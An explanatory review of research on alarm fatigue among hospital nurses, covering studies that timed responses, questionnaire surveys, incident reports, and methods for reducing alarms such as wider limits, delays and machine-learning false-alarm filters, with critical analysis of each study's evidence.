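In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer suggested distinguishing *compliance*, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which means taking no action while it is quiet. Someone can distrust an alarm when it sounds but still trust it when it is quiet. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed events reduce reliance.

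The chemical plant experiments fit this theory. Participants who could check the containers almost never checked after a green light when 98% of green lights were correct. When 93% were correct, they checked about 40% of the time, but only about 9% of the time under the heavier workload. Other experiments have found that false alarms also reduce reliance, and Manzey and colleagues concede that they did not design theirs to resolve the question.

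If the two kinds of trust are separate, a nurse may check too little both when the oxygen alarm sounds and when it is silent. She learns from frequent false alarms to discount the alarm, but her workload leaves her dependent on it to detect problems.

### Where the effect did not appear

Results from aviation are mixed. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), had student pilots perform a tracking task while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with the alerts less and did better at tracking.

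Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts warning working air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or reacted later. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference version of the analysis covering five centres, also reports that centres with more false alerts did not have more aircraft coming too close.

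Two facts about the controllers' alerts partly reconcile this finding with the laboratory work. Controllers already have the aircraft on a radar screen, so an alert often confirms something they know, whereas a nurse in another room can't see her patient. The alerts were also correct more than half the time, well above the 25% at which Getty and colleagues found slower responses.

### What the Philadelphia cameras recorded

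In their 2015 video study, Bonafide and colleagues wrote that little evidence supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals. They knew of one earlier study linking alarm exposure to response time, in which Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses responded more slowly to low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of orthopaedic surgery patients who had the most alarms.

In a Philadelphia study, 87.1% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care were nonactionable, as were 99.0% on the general ward. When no clinician was in the room, clinicians took a median of 3.3 minutes to respond to potentially critical alarms in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. For a quarter of these alarms, they took more than 14 minutes in intensive care and more than 22 minutes on the ward.

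The researchers then counted the nonactionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. They could do this only for the 647 alarms that came after two hours of filming.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
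| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long in the group with the highest alarm load as in the group with the lowest. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed between groups, but the slowest responses differed, and some took over an hour. Alarm load and response time were statistically related in both places, but the highest group did not differ significantly from the middle group in either.

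Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. Hours with more alarms also tend to be busier. *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments* (2026) collected 184 surveys from staff and found a moderate correlation of 0.53 between alarm workload and overall workload. Some of the delay in Philadelphia could therefore have come from nurses' lack of time.

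The results also allow another explanation, because the researchers counted only the alarms from one patient, not all the alarms the nurse heard. If a restless toddler set off 80 needless alarms in two hours, the nurse may have learned that this toddler's alarms meant little while staying alert to her other patients. Her distrust would then be limited to that child's monitor, and quite possibly justified.

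Four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras, so responses may be even slower when nurses aren't being filmed.

### The larger study of 2017

The same group later filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours on one of the hospital's medical units. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or one in 235, were actionable. After adjustment for other factors, the median response time from outside the room was 10.4 minutes.

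| Comparison | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm, or any other alarm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| Nurse caring for one child, or for more | 3.5 min | 10.6 min |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience, or more | 4.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Child on the complex care service, or not | 5.3 min | 11.1 min |
| Earlier alarm from the child had needed intervention, or not | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
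| No family in the room, or family present | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

In the 2017 study, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The 2015 study had found that it did, and the later result is a serious problem for the simple account in which each needless alarm slows the next response a little. But the two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2017 study did not include intensive care, where the earlier effect was clearest, and the typical response on the ward had hardly changed in the 2015 study either. Nobody appears to have repeated the intensive care measurement with a proper adjustment for workload.

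Staffing had one of the largest effects on response time. Nurses with a single patient responded three times as fast as those with more, which suggests that much of the delay comes from lack of time or distance from the bed. Response times also lengthened slightly with each hour of a shift, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. Nurses responded more slowly when family was present, which may mean that they count on parents to call for help, though the cameras could not show that.

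The figures for experience are harder to interpret. The study found that more experienced nurses responded more slowly. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports the researchers' suggestion that long-term exposure may matter more than exposure over a few hours. That would explain the finding, since experienced nurses have heard years of needless alarms. But they would also respond more slowly if they had learned which alarms can wait.

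### Do nurses ignore the right alarms?

Bonafide takes the more favourable view. He told HealthDay that the nurses did a great job of predicting which alarms would be important, and delayed responses did not endanger any of the 100 children. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses reached the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. His group theorizes that nurses use rules of thumb to estimate how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening, and that several of the factors in the table influence this estimate. For example, nurses would judge an alarm more likely to be life-threatening if the child had already needed help that day.

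Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurse researchers Sowan and Reed criticized the response times in a commentary published with the study, calling them "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital.

The difference between one minute and ten is strong evidence that nurses do not ignore alarms at random, but weaker evidence that their judgement is safe. Part of the difference may come from the definition of "actionable", since most alarms are classed that way because somebody treated the child. A nurse who arrives within a minute may find the child's oxygen still low and do something about it. If she had arrived ten minutes later, the child might have recovered, and the alarm would have counted as nonactionable. The group's 2015 definition also included alarms that should have led to treatment, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

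Fifty actionable alarms is also a very small sample for estimating how often nurses miss one. If none of the 100 patients in a study are harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) examined nurses' reasoning directly. Observers followed nurses for two hours at a time and asked them to think aloud about each alarm. Nurses who did not respond often cited something reassuring about the patient or the situation, and only 14 responses (7%) called for an intervention. This supports the idea that the nurses were using judgement. However, they could only explain alarms they noticed, so the method reveals little about any they had stopped hearing. Being observed also gave them a reason to sound thoughtful.

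Good judgement could also lead a nurse into the dangerous habit of assuming that alarms need no action. On the 2017 ward, that assumption would have been right 234 times out of 235, and she would have had very little practice at recognising an alarm that did need action.

### Newborns and emergency patients

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, measured nurses' responses to critical alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns with private rooms. A camera on the monitor photographed the door every five seconds. Over 2,369 hours, ten babies had 5,967 critical alarms, which also went to the nurses' handheld devices.

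A nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. For the rest, a nurse came within 90 seconds 26% of the time. The study's median response time of 55 seconds covers only these responses and excludes the other 74%, when no nurse came within 90 seconds.

Most of the alarms were brief. Half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded with no nurse in the room ended within 10 seconds, before a nurse could have walked there. Each additional 20 seconds of alarm raised the odds of a prompt response by 15%. The odds were 47% higher for a slow heart rate than for low oxygen, and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. Nurses seem to wait to see whether an alarm will stop by itself. It usually does, but waiting carries a risk for very premature babies. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking low-oxygen episodes of more than 60 seconds to death and disability in babies born at 27 weeks or earlier,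 though this link doesn't prove that faster responses would prevent the harm.

The number of alarms alone does not explain how promptly nurses responded to each baby. The two babies with the most alarms had 1,573 and 1,284. After adjustment for the type and length of alarm, nurses were far less likely than average to come promptly to the first, who had a chronic lung disease, and more likely than average to come promptly to the second. They were most responsive to a baby with a bloodstream infection, who had 517 alarms. Across the study, nurses responded more slowly to chronically ill babies and faster to unstable ones. Ten babies are too few to separate the effects of illness and alarm load, but the pattern is more consistent with nurses using their judgement than with general numbness to alarms.

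The newest direct measurement comes from three Swedish emergency departments. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, extracted 396,011 alarms from two months of monitor records. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones.

Clinicians confirmed alarms more slowly when there were more of them, but only slightly more slowly when the alarms were severe. The median confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour for severe alarms, and for about every 5 for less severe ones. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour in the early morning to 350 in the afternoon. An increase of that size would add about 2 seconds to the median confirmation time for severe alarms and 52 seconds for less severe ones.

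In interviews at the same departments, some staff thought that frequent alarms delayed responses to clinical alarms, while others believed that they still reacted quickly to severe ones. The records support the second view, but they don't show that patients got help in 11 seconds, because confirming an alarm only means pressing a button, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true. The less severe alarms also stopped on their own when the reading returned to normal, so staff had little reason to confirm them quickly. Staff in an open emergency department are often close to the monitor, unlike a nurse on a corridor of private rooms.

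### What questionnaires measure

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 ask staff about alarms rather than timing their responses. A common instrument is the alarm fatigue questionnaire by Torabizadeh and colleagues. Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues gave it to 400 Polish nurses in *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* (2023). Questionnaires are cheap and can reach far more nurses than cameras can, but a high score does not necessarily mean a slow response. In *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* (2023), intensive care nurses had high fatigue scores overall but reported responding to alarms immediately. Their scores also did not correlate significantly with their mental workload.

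Joshi and colleagues used a questionnaire and cameras on the same unit, so their study allows a comparison between what nurses reported and what they did. Most of the 56 nurses who answered the questionnaire considered critical alarms clinically relevant, and they did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle. Yet only 23% said they went to the room immediately, and the cameras recorded a prompt response to 26% of alarms. The first percentage counts nurses and the second counts alarms, but the nurses seem to have described their own behaviour fairly accurately. They responded promptly to few alarms even though they did not feel overwhelmed, which does not fit the usual meaning of "fatigue".

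Self-reports may be less reliable on the details. Many of the Dutch nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room, but the cameras in Philadelphia showed nurses taking almost twice as long to respond when family members were present. Both could be true because the hospitals differ, but a questionnaire in Philadelphia might well have produced a wrong result.

The results also depend on who replies. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026), 92 of the 200 nursing staff invited in São Paulo took part. Those most annoyed by alarms may have been the most eager to reply, or the most overworked may have had no time to.

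These studies are better at measuring the effect on staff. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), a review, cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and sleep problems related to alarms. These problems are a good reason to reduce alarms even if every patient gets a prompt response.

Interviews can also reveal reasons for slow responses that response times alone don't show. The nurses Liu and colleagues interviewed said they put emergency patients first when the unit was short of staff. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), a nurse said, "No training has ever told me what the ventilator alarm sounds like." Her delay in recognising that alarm would be due to a lack of training rather than fatigue.

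Studies that observe responses to alarms also need to define those responses carefully. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) found that nurses in intensive care responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received new guidance. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs, and dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Silencing an alarm without investigating its cause counted as ineffective, even if the nurse had correctly guessed that nothing was wrong.

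### Evidence that patients die

The studies that timed responses are too small to measure effects on deaths, so the evidence of harm comes mainly from incident reports. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Bonafide and colleagues note that in 2013 the commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor.

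These reports show that patients have died in events involving alarms, and at more than one or two careless hospitals, but they can't show how often this happens. Hospitals report voluntarily, so the 98 reported events are an unknown fraction of the total, and a rise in reports could mean more deaths or more candour. Nor can the reports be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many alarms sounded over the same period, or how many late responses did no harm. Hospitals are also much more likely to report a death than a patient who lay unattended for twenty minutes and recovered, so the 80 deaths among the 98 events don't mean that a missed alarm is usually fatal.

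"Alarm-related" events are a broader category than those caused by alarm fatigue. They can involve an alarm that someone had switched off, that had the wrong limits, or that was too quiet to hear. When a hospital lists fatigue as a contributing factor in a death, it is judging after the fact, usually without having measured how many alarms the staff had heard or how quickly they had responded to earlier ones.

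The case that became public in 2010, in which staff recalled none of the alarms before a patient's cardiac arrest, shows how difficult that judgement is. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. To test that conclusion, they would have needed to know whether the nurses could hear the alarms from where they were working, what else the nurses were doing at the time, and whether they had been responding to this patient's alarms earlier in the shift. Cameras like those in Philadelphia could have recorded most of this.

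## What reduces alarm load and what it risks

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms without firm evidence that alarm fatigue kills patients. Nurses want fewer alarms, accreditors expect hospitals to manage them, and many units have reported large reductions after changing a setting or a routine. Large reductions are easy to achieve, since even switching off monitors lowers the number of alarms. Patients benefit only if nurses respond sooner when something is wrong or if fewer patients are injured, and a unit can halve its alarms without changing either.

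### A lower oxygen limit at UCSF

The simplest method is to widen the limit, so that a reading has to get worse before the alarm sounds. UCSF Health did this for adults on continuous pulse oximetry, as Wendy Horton, who heads its adult services, describes in Becker's Hospital Review. With the limit at 92%, the monitors produced 58 low-oxygen alarms per patient per day. Staff found that in 70% of these alarms the reading never went below 88%, and that half ended within 30 seconds. They lowered the limit to 88% on two pilot units. Alarms fell by about 70%, and detection took 11 seconds longer.

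This takes the count from 58 alarms a day to about 17, or from one every 25 minutes to one every 83. A nurse with four such patients would go from an alarm every 6 minutes to one every 21. What the change means for safety depends on how a patient's oxygen behaves:

| Oxygen reading | Limit at 92% | Limit at 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Dips to 90% for 20 seconds and recovers | Alarm | No alarm |
| Falls steadily to 80% | Alarm | Alarm, about 11 seconds later |
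| Settles at 89% for several hours | Alarm | No alarm |
| Drops to 70% because the sensor has slipped | Alarm | Alarm |

The 11-second figure applies only to patients whose oxygen keeps falling. The alarm never sounds for a patient who settles at 89%. Horton also gives no range for the figure, and a fall of four points in 11 seconds is fast. A patient with slowly worsening pneumonia could take an hour to drop four points. Oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin, so a patient who reads 89% may have a true level below 88%.

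Horton writes that 70% of the old alarms never led to "true clinical deterioration", and later that 70% never led to a reading below 88%. These are different claims, because a patient can deteriorate with an oxygen level of 90%, particularly if someone has been turning up the oxygen supply. The 70% reduction in alarms is not independent evidence of safety either. If 70% of episodes never fall below 88%, moving the limit there removes about 70% of the alarms whether or not the patients deteriorate.

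### What would show that the change is safe

A patient whose oxygen is falling has to wait for the alarm and then for the nurse:

Time to help = time until the alarm sounds + time until someone responds

The lower limit adds about 11 seconds to the wait for the alarm. On the Philadelphia ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed in their first study, the typical wait for a nurse was 9.8 minutes, so responses would need to be only 2% faster to make up for the delay. That improvement seems achievable, but it isn't safe to assume, because the typical response time on that ward hardly varied with alarm load. UCSF would have to time responses before and after the change, starting when the oxygen level falls rather than when the alarm sounds.

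It would also have to follow the patients who settle between 88% and 91%, recording how long they stay there and how many later die or need an emergency team, resuscitation or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Units that kept the 92% limit over the same months would make the best comparison, since season, staffing and the mix of patients can all change from year to year. Horton lists escalation patterns and patient outcomes among the things UCSF is still watching, but gives no results for them.

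Hospitals can check new limits more quickly against past emergencies. *Inpatient-Derived Vital Sign Parameters Implementation* describes a children's unit that cut its alarms by 21% with new limits for heart rate and breathing rate. The team looked up the rates recorded at the time of emergencies and found that every patient outside the old limits was also outside the new ones. UCSF could test the 88% limit in the same way, but it should include the hours before each emergency, because an alarm that sounds only when the heart stops would come too late.

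Hospitals can also test settings on stored data. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, took the oxygen readings of 962 intensive care patients and simulated limits from 84% to 90% with delays from 10 to 60 seconds. Hospitals can use this method to see how many alarms each combination would produce before they change any monitors. It can't show how patients would have fared without the alarms that a new setting removes, because their nurses were responding to the original alarms.

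### Waiting before the alarm sounds

A delay keeps the limit the same but sounds the alarm only if the reading stays beyond it for a set time. Half of the alarms in the UCSF figures ended within 30 seconds, so a 30-second delay at 92% would have removed roughly 29 of the 58 daily alarms, compared with about 41 for the lower limit. With the delay, the alarm would still have sounded for the patient who settles at 89%, but for patients whose oxygen kept falling it would have sounded 30 seconds later, compared with 11 seconds later under the lower limit.

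*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites studies in which alarm delays reduced false alarms by 25% to 67%. Delays are particularly risky for patients whose readings fluctuate. If the timer restarts each time the reading recovers, a patient whose reading repeatedly drops below the limit for 20 seconds may never trigger an alarm with a 30-second delay.

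A graded delay avoids some of this trade-off by waiting less when the reading is worse. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of one in the paediatric intensive care unit and the cardiac ward of Stanford's children's hospital. The researchers counted alarms for 1,509 patients over three four-week periods: before the change, after it and two years later. The median number of alarms per monitored patient-day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% on the cardiac ward, and the reduction lasted. Rapid response calls, emergency transfers and resuscitations did not increase.

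*Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022), a conference poster about the same project, lists the settings. For most children, the monitor waited 60 seconds before sounding an alarm at a reading of 80–89%, 30 seconds at 70–79% and 15 seconds at 60–69%. Below 60%, it sounded at once. Children whose heart defects mix oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood normally run at 75–85%, so they had their own settings.

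Besides delaying alarms, the team raised the threshold for reporting extra heartbeats to 20 a minute. It also set the breathing-rate limits at 0 and 100, so almost the only breathing alarm left was the separate one for breathing that has nearly stopped. Based on the poster's averages, the drop in oxygen alarms accounts for about 60% of the total reduction, and the drop in breathing alarms for most of the rest.

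The size of the fall depends heavily on how one counts it. The paper and the poster cover the same 2,034 patient-days before the change and 1,968 after it, yet the falls they give range from 66% to 100%:

| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median per patient-day, intensive care (paper) | – | – | 75% |
| Median per patient-day, cardiac ward (paper) | – | – | 82% |
| Median per patient-day, intensive care (poster) | 6 | 0 | 100% |
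| Median per patient-day, cardiac ward (poster) | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Mean per patient-day, intensive care (poster) | 19.11 | 6.20 | 68% |
| Mean per patient-day, cardiac ward (poster) | 25.67 | 8.66 | 66% |
| Median per patient-day with at least one alarm, both units (poster) | 15 | 4 | 73% |

The poster's medians fall to zero because at least half of the patient-days after the change had none of the alarms it counted, which were for oxygen, breathing rate and extra heartbeats. Excluding the days without alarms gives a fall of 73%, close to the paper's 75%, so the paper's figure may exclude them too. The mean fell by about two thirds. It is a better guide than the median to what a nurse hears in a shift because it reflects the few patients with very many alarms.

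The timing of the poster's two counts also weakens the comparison. The first was in the summer of 2019 and the second in the autumn of 2020, during the pandemic, when the patients may have been different. Nurses reported fewer needless alarms and a better capacity to respond. Families did not report better sleep, and on the poster their answers were slightly worse than before, which Yang and colleagues think may reflect the pandemic. Philips' *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (2026), a monitor manufacturer's summary of the study, reports a 74% reduction at two years and omits the result on sleep.

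### Fitting the monitor to the patient

Hospital-wide alarm limits suit the average patient, but staff can adjust them for each patient. Nobody did this for the UCSF patient whose irregular rhythm set off 211 alarms an hour. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, includes a US study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15% cut nonactionable alarms by 43%. The risk is that if a nurse widens the heart-rate limit each time a patient's pulse climbs, the monitor will stay quiet while the patient gets steadily worse.

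Better sensor care should be the safest method, because it removes false alarms. Electrode gel dries out, so some units clean the skin and replace the electrodes every day. A children's unit described by Patient Safety Solutions started with an alarm every three to four minutes per clinician, according to the original report, *Utilizing Data and Alarm Champions to Enhance Alarm Management* (2024). The unit replaced its three-lead heart monitoring with five leads, so that one loose lead would cause fewer false alarms. Together with a longer delay before oxygen alarms, this cut alarms per bed by 29%. A lower oxygen limit on the same unit had reduced oxygen alarms by only 10%, compared with 70% at UCSF. The likely effect of a new limit therefore depends on how many of a unit's readings fall between the old and new limits.

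Electrode care will prevent fewer false rhythm alarms than its popularity suggests, at least at hospitals like UCSF, where poor signals caused few of the false alarms.

The largest reductions often come from monitoring fewer patients. Healio's *Changing defaults could help hospitals reduce pulse oximetry alarm fatigue* (2023) describes a project at Children's Mercy Kansas City, outside intensive care and cardiology. The hospital lowered its oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 88%, made occasional checks the default, and required doctors to give a reason for ordering continuous monitoring. Over three and a half years, the project covered 120,408 patient-days and 2.98 million oxygen alarms, or about 25 a day for each patient. If a child's oxygen falls just after an occasional check, staff may not find out until the next one, which can be hours later. The method is therefore reasonable only for patients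 who are very unlikely to deteriorate suddenly.

Hospitals usually introduce several of these methods together, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. HealthExec's *A team-based approach to reducing cardiac monitor alarms* reports that alarms at one hospital fell from 180 to 40 per patient-day in 2013, after it introduced daily electrode changes, individual limits and delays, and a procedure for stopping monitoring when a patient no longer needed it. Any one of these changes could have produced most of the fall.

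A system can route an alarm to the assigned nurse's phone instead of sounding it across the unit, which changes who hears the alarm but not how many alarms there are. Goodlede's *The Hospital That Silenced the Machines* describes a pilot at Royal Cornwall Hospitals in England that treats alarm sounds as data to route. The pilot is in its second phase, and other hospitals using the approach have not yet reported outcomes.

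Routing can make a unit much quieter, but a routed alarm depends on one person and on the network, whereas any passing nurse can respond to an alarm that sounds in the corridor. Routing also makes alarm counts harder to interpret. A second summary, from Philips (2026), reports that a children's cardiac unit went from 71 to 22 alarm notifications per monitored bed-day over three and a half years, with no increase in safety events. Notifications can fall because fewer alarms reach a phone, even if the bedside monitor sounds as often as before.

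### Machine-learning filters

A filter is designed to distinguish a slipped sensor from a sick patient, which a wider limit or a longer delay cannot do. When the monitor detects an abnormal rhythm, the filter examines the last seconds or minutes of several signals and estimates whether the alarm is true. If the ECG appears to show a lethal rhythm while the finger sensor still records a strong, regular pulse, the ECG is probably wrong. Monitors already collect both signals, so a filter needs no new sensors.

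The 2015 challenge run by PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, and the Computing in Cardiology conference made this a common research problem. Its public data contain 750 intensive care alarms of five types, about a third of them true. According to Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, the strongest entries checked heartbeats on the ECG against the pulse. The score penalises a silenced true alarm five times as heavily as a false alarm that gets through:

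Score = (true kept + false silenced) ÷ (true kept + false silenced + false kept + 5 × true silenced)

Ramachandran (2026) reports in *SigmaMedStat* that the winning score in one of the challenge's two events was 81.39 out of 100 and that the highest published score since then is 83.08.

A penalty of five is too low for a hospital. Syed and Yasaei use the same score on a test set of 137 true and 345 false alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Leaving every alarm on would score 28 and silencing every alarm would score 33, so by this measure a hospital would do better to switch off its ventricular tachycardia alarms. The score is useful for ranking filters, but it should not be used to decide whether one is safe to install.

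It is also worse for software to silence a true alarm than for a nurse to ignore it. A nurse who hears an alarm but doesn't respond right away may still glance at a screen or go to the patient a minute later. If a filter suppresses the alarm, she has no reason to do either, and she may check less often if she has come to trust the monitor's silence.

Recent filters vary widely in accuracy. Ramachandran trained one on 498 of the challenge recordings, using only the last 60 seconds before each alarm. It silenced 288 of 340 false alarms but also 65 of 158 true ones. Ramachandran considers it insufficient for clinical use on its own. Its confidence was above 80% in 85 of its 117 errors, so passing doubtful cases to a nurse would have caught only a minority of the errors. An earlier system by Mousavi and colleagues, which used up to five minutes of recording, kept 94% of true alarms and silenced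 92% of false ones.

A newer collection, VTaC, holds 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three US hospitals, each labelled by at least two experts. *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) used it to train deep-learning classifiers. Syed and Yasaei went further and tried to guarantee a limit on the harm, using a filter that can keep an alarm, suppress it or defer it for review. The user sets a limit, such as 5%, on the share of suppressed alarms that may be true. The software looks for a rule that meets this limit with 95% confidence, and suppresses nothing if it cannot find one. With a 5% limit, it suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms in the test set and 1.5% of the true ones, or about 2 of 137.

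The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It limits the share of *suppressed alarms* that are true, but a clinician would want to know the share of *true alarms* that are suppressed. In repeated tests on the whole collection, a version with a 5% limit silenced 105 of 4,323 true alarms (2.4%), and with a 10% limit it silenced 690 (16%). The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, but several often come from the same patient. When Syed and Yasaei chose the rule on one set of alarms and checked it on another, it met the 5% limit in only 1 of 15 runs, and a simpler version met it in 6 of 15.

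In one month of 2013, monitors at UCSF produced 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms, about 510 of them true. If the filter worked as well there as on its test set, it would silence about 2,500 false alarms and 8 true ones. The share of the remaining alarms that were true would rise from 13% to 37%, close to the 39% at which people in Getty's laboratory study still responded quickly. This could make a very serious alarm much more believable, but the units would hardly be quieter, because 2,500 alarms are less than 1% of the 381,560 that sounded aloud that month.

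The risk is harder to estimate. Twelve of that month's episodes were long and life-threatening. If the filter were equally likely to silence any true alarm, it would silence the alarms for about two such episodes a year in these 77 beds. The real figure may be lower because long episodes are probably easier to recognise than short ones, but two tests with a few hundred alarms are too small to show that.

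Fernandes and colleagues propose labelling doubtful alarms instead of suppressing them. Their program estimates the probability that an alarm is false from the sensor's battery, the age of the electrodes, and whether the patient has moved or changed position, and it can show the estimate to the nurse. They tested it in a simulation of four patients, and staff would have to type in half of the program's inputs. Labelling leaves the decision with the nurse but doesn't reduce the noise, and a nurse who sees "probably false" on every alarm from one bed may soon ignore them all.

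Nearly all of these filters test whether an alarm is true, which addresses only part of the problem. Nearly all the heart-rate alarms in the Philadelphia intensive care unit were correct but needed no action, so even a perfect filter for false alarms would have let them through. Some commercial products target nonactionable alarms directly. *CalmWave’s pilot demonstrates 58% reduction in non-actionable ICU alarms*, an announcement from the US hospital group Wellstar, describes the first six weeks with one such product. Wellstar says technical alarms fell by over 50%, but the interruptions it cites fell from 68 to 36 an hour, which is 47%. It also says nurses got alerts to deterioration "up to 15 minutes earlier", which is the best case, not the typical one.

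### Evidence on responses and injuries

Most of the evidence is about the number of alarms. Stirner, Rester and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses*, found 17 studies in intensive care, only one of which assigned nurses at random. Most used non-randomized designs, such as measuring a unit before and after a change. The majority reported fewer alarms, but three reported more. Units tend to start these projects when their alarms are at their worst, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

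Stirner and colleagues credit 12 of the 17 studies with reducing alarm fatigue, and say that the reduction was statistically significant in only three. Even the count of 12 looks generous, because by their own classification only eight of the 17 studies measured alarm fatigue, and seven of the 12 did not. One of the 12 is a 2016 study by Sowan and colleagues, whose title calls new default settings and standard training "insufficient to improve alarm fatigue". Stirner and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies they reviewed, and they do not clearly recommend any one method.

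Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reached a similar position in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, based on 13 publications on noise and alarms. They judged the studies too different to combine statistically, found no proof that bundles of measures work better than single ones, and called the safety effects of alarm management uncertain.

The randomised trial, by Bi and colleagues in China (2020), compared 47 nurses who received training in alarm management with 46 who did not. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reports that the training reduced both alarm fatigue and false alarms. This supports training, but the fatigue result comes from a questionnaire, and nurses who have just been taught to manage alarms may rate themselves more favourably.

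Few studies have measured whether nurses respond faster. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) tested a laminated checklist placed under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days, and compared that unit with three others. The checklist reminded nurses to check the monitor and its limits, recognise the type of alarm and document what they did. Average response times fell from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium-priority ones and from 13 to 10 for high-priority ones. The other units did not improve.

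This is encouraging for such a cheap measure, but the study has serious weaknesses. Researchers timed responses on only one day before and one day after, and the nurses knew they were being timed. The comparison units had no high-priority alarms, and several of their other results are identical before and after, including an average of 56.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 24.6, which is very unlikely for two separate days of observation. The study also provides little evidence about reducing alarm load, since repeated alarms fell by only about a tenth. Topçu and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Lewis and Oster, as showing that a bundle of alarm measures cut alarms by 31%, but Stirner and colleagues list the same study among those in which alarms increased.

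In the Swedish emergency departments that Johansson and colleagues studied, staff typically confirmed the most serious alarms within seconds, so reducing alarm load may save little time on those alarms there and in similar places. Patients on general wards in Philadelphia waited about ten minutes, so response times on general wards could improve much more if alarm load is what delays the nurses.

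There is almost no evidence that reducing alarms leads to fewer patient injuries. Stirner and colleagues list alarm fatigue and its causes, such as alarm counts and noise, as the outcomes of their 17 studies, but not injuries. Projects that do check patients for signs of harm, like the one at Stanford, generally report no increase. Some track an earlier warning sign instead of injuries. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) set out to halve brief oxygen alarms from 14 per baby per hour, and tracked how long the babies stayed within their target range of 90–95%. This measure can reveal a problem much sooner than counting deaths, because every baby contributes hours of data.

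Injuries are too rare for one hospital to study easily. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

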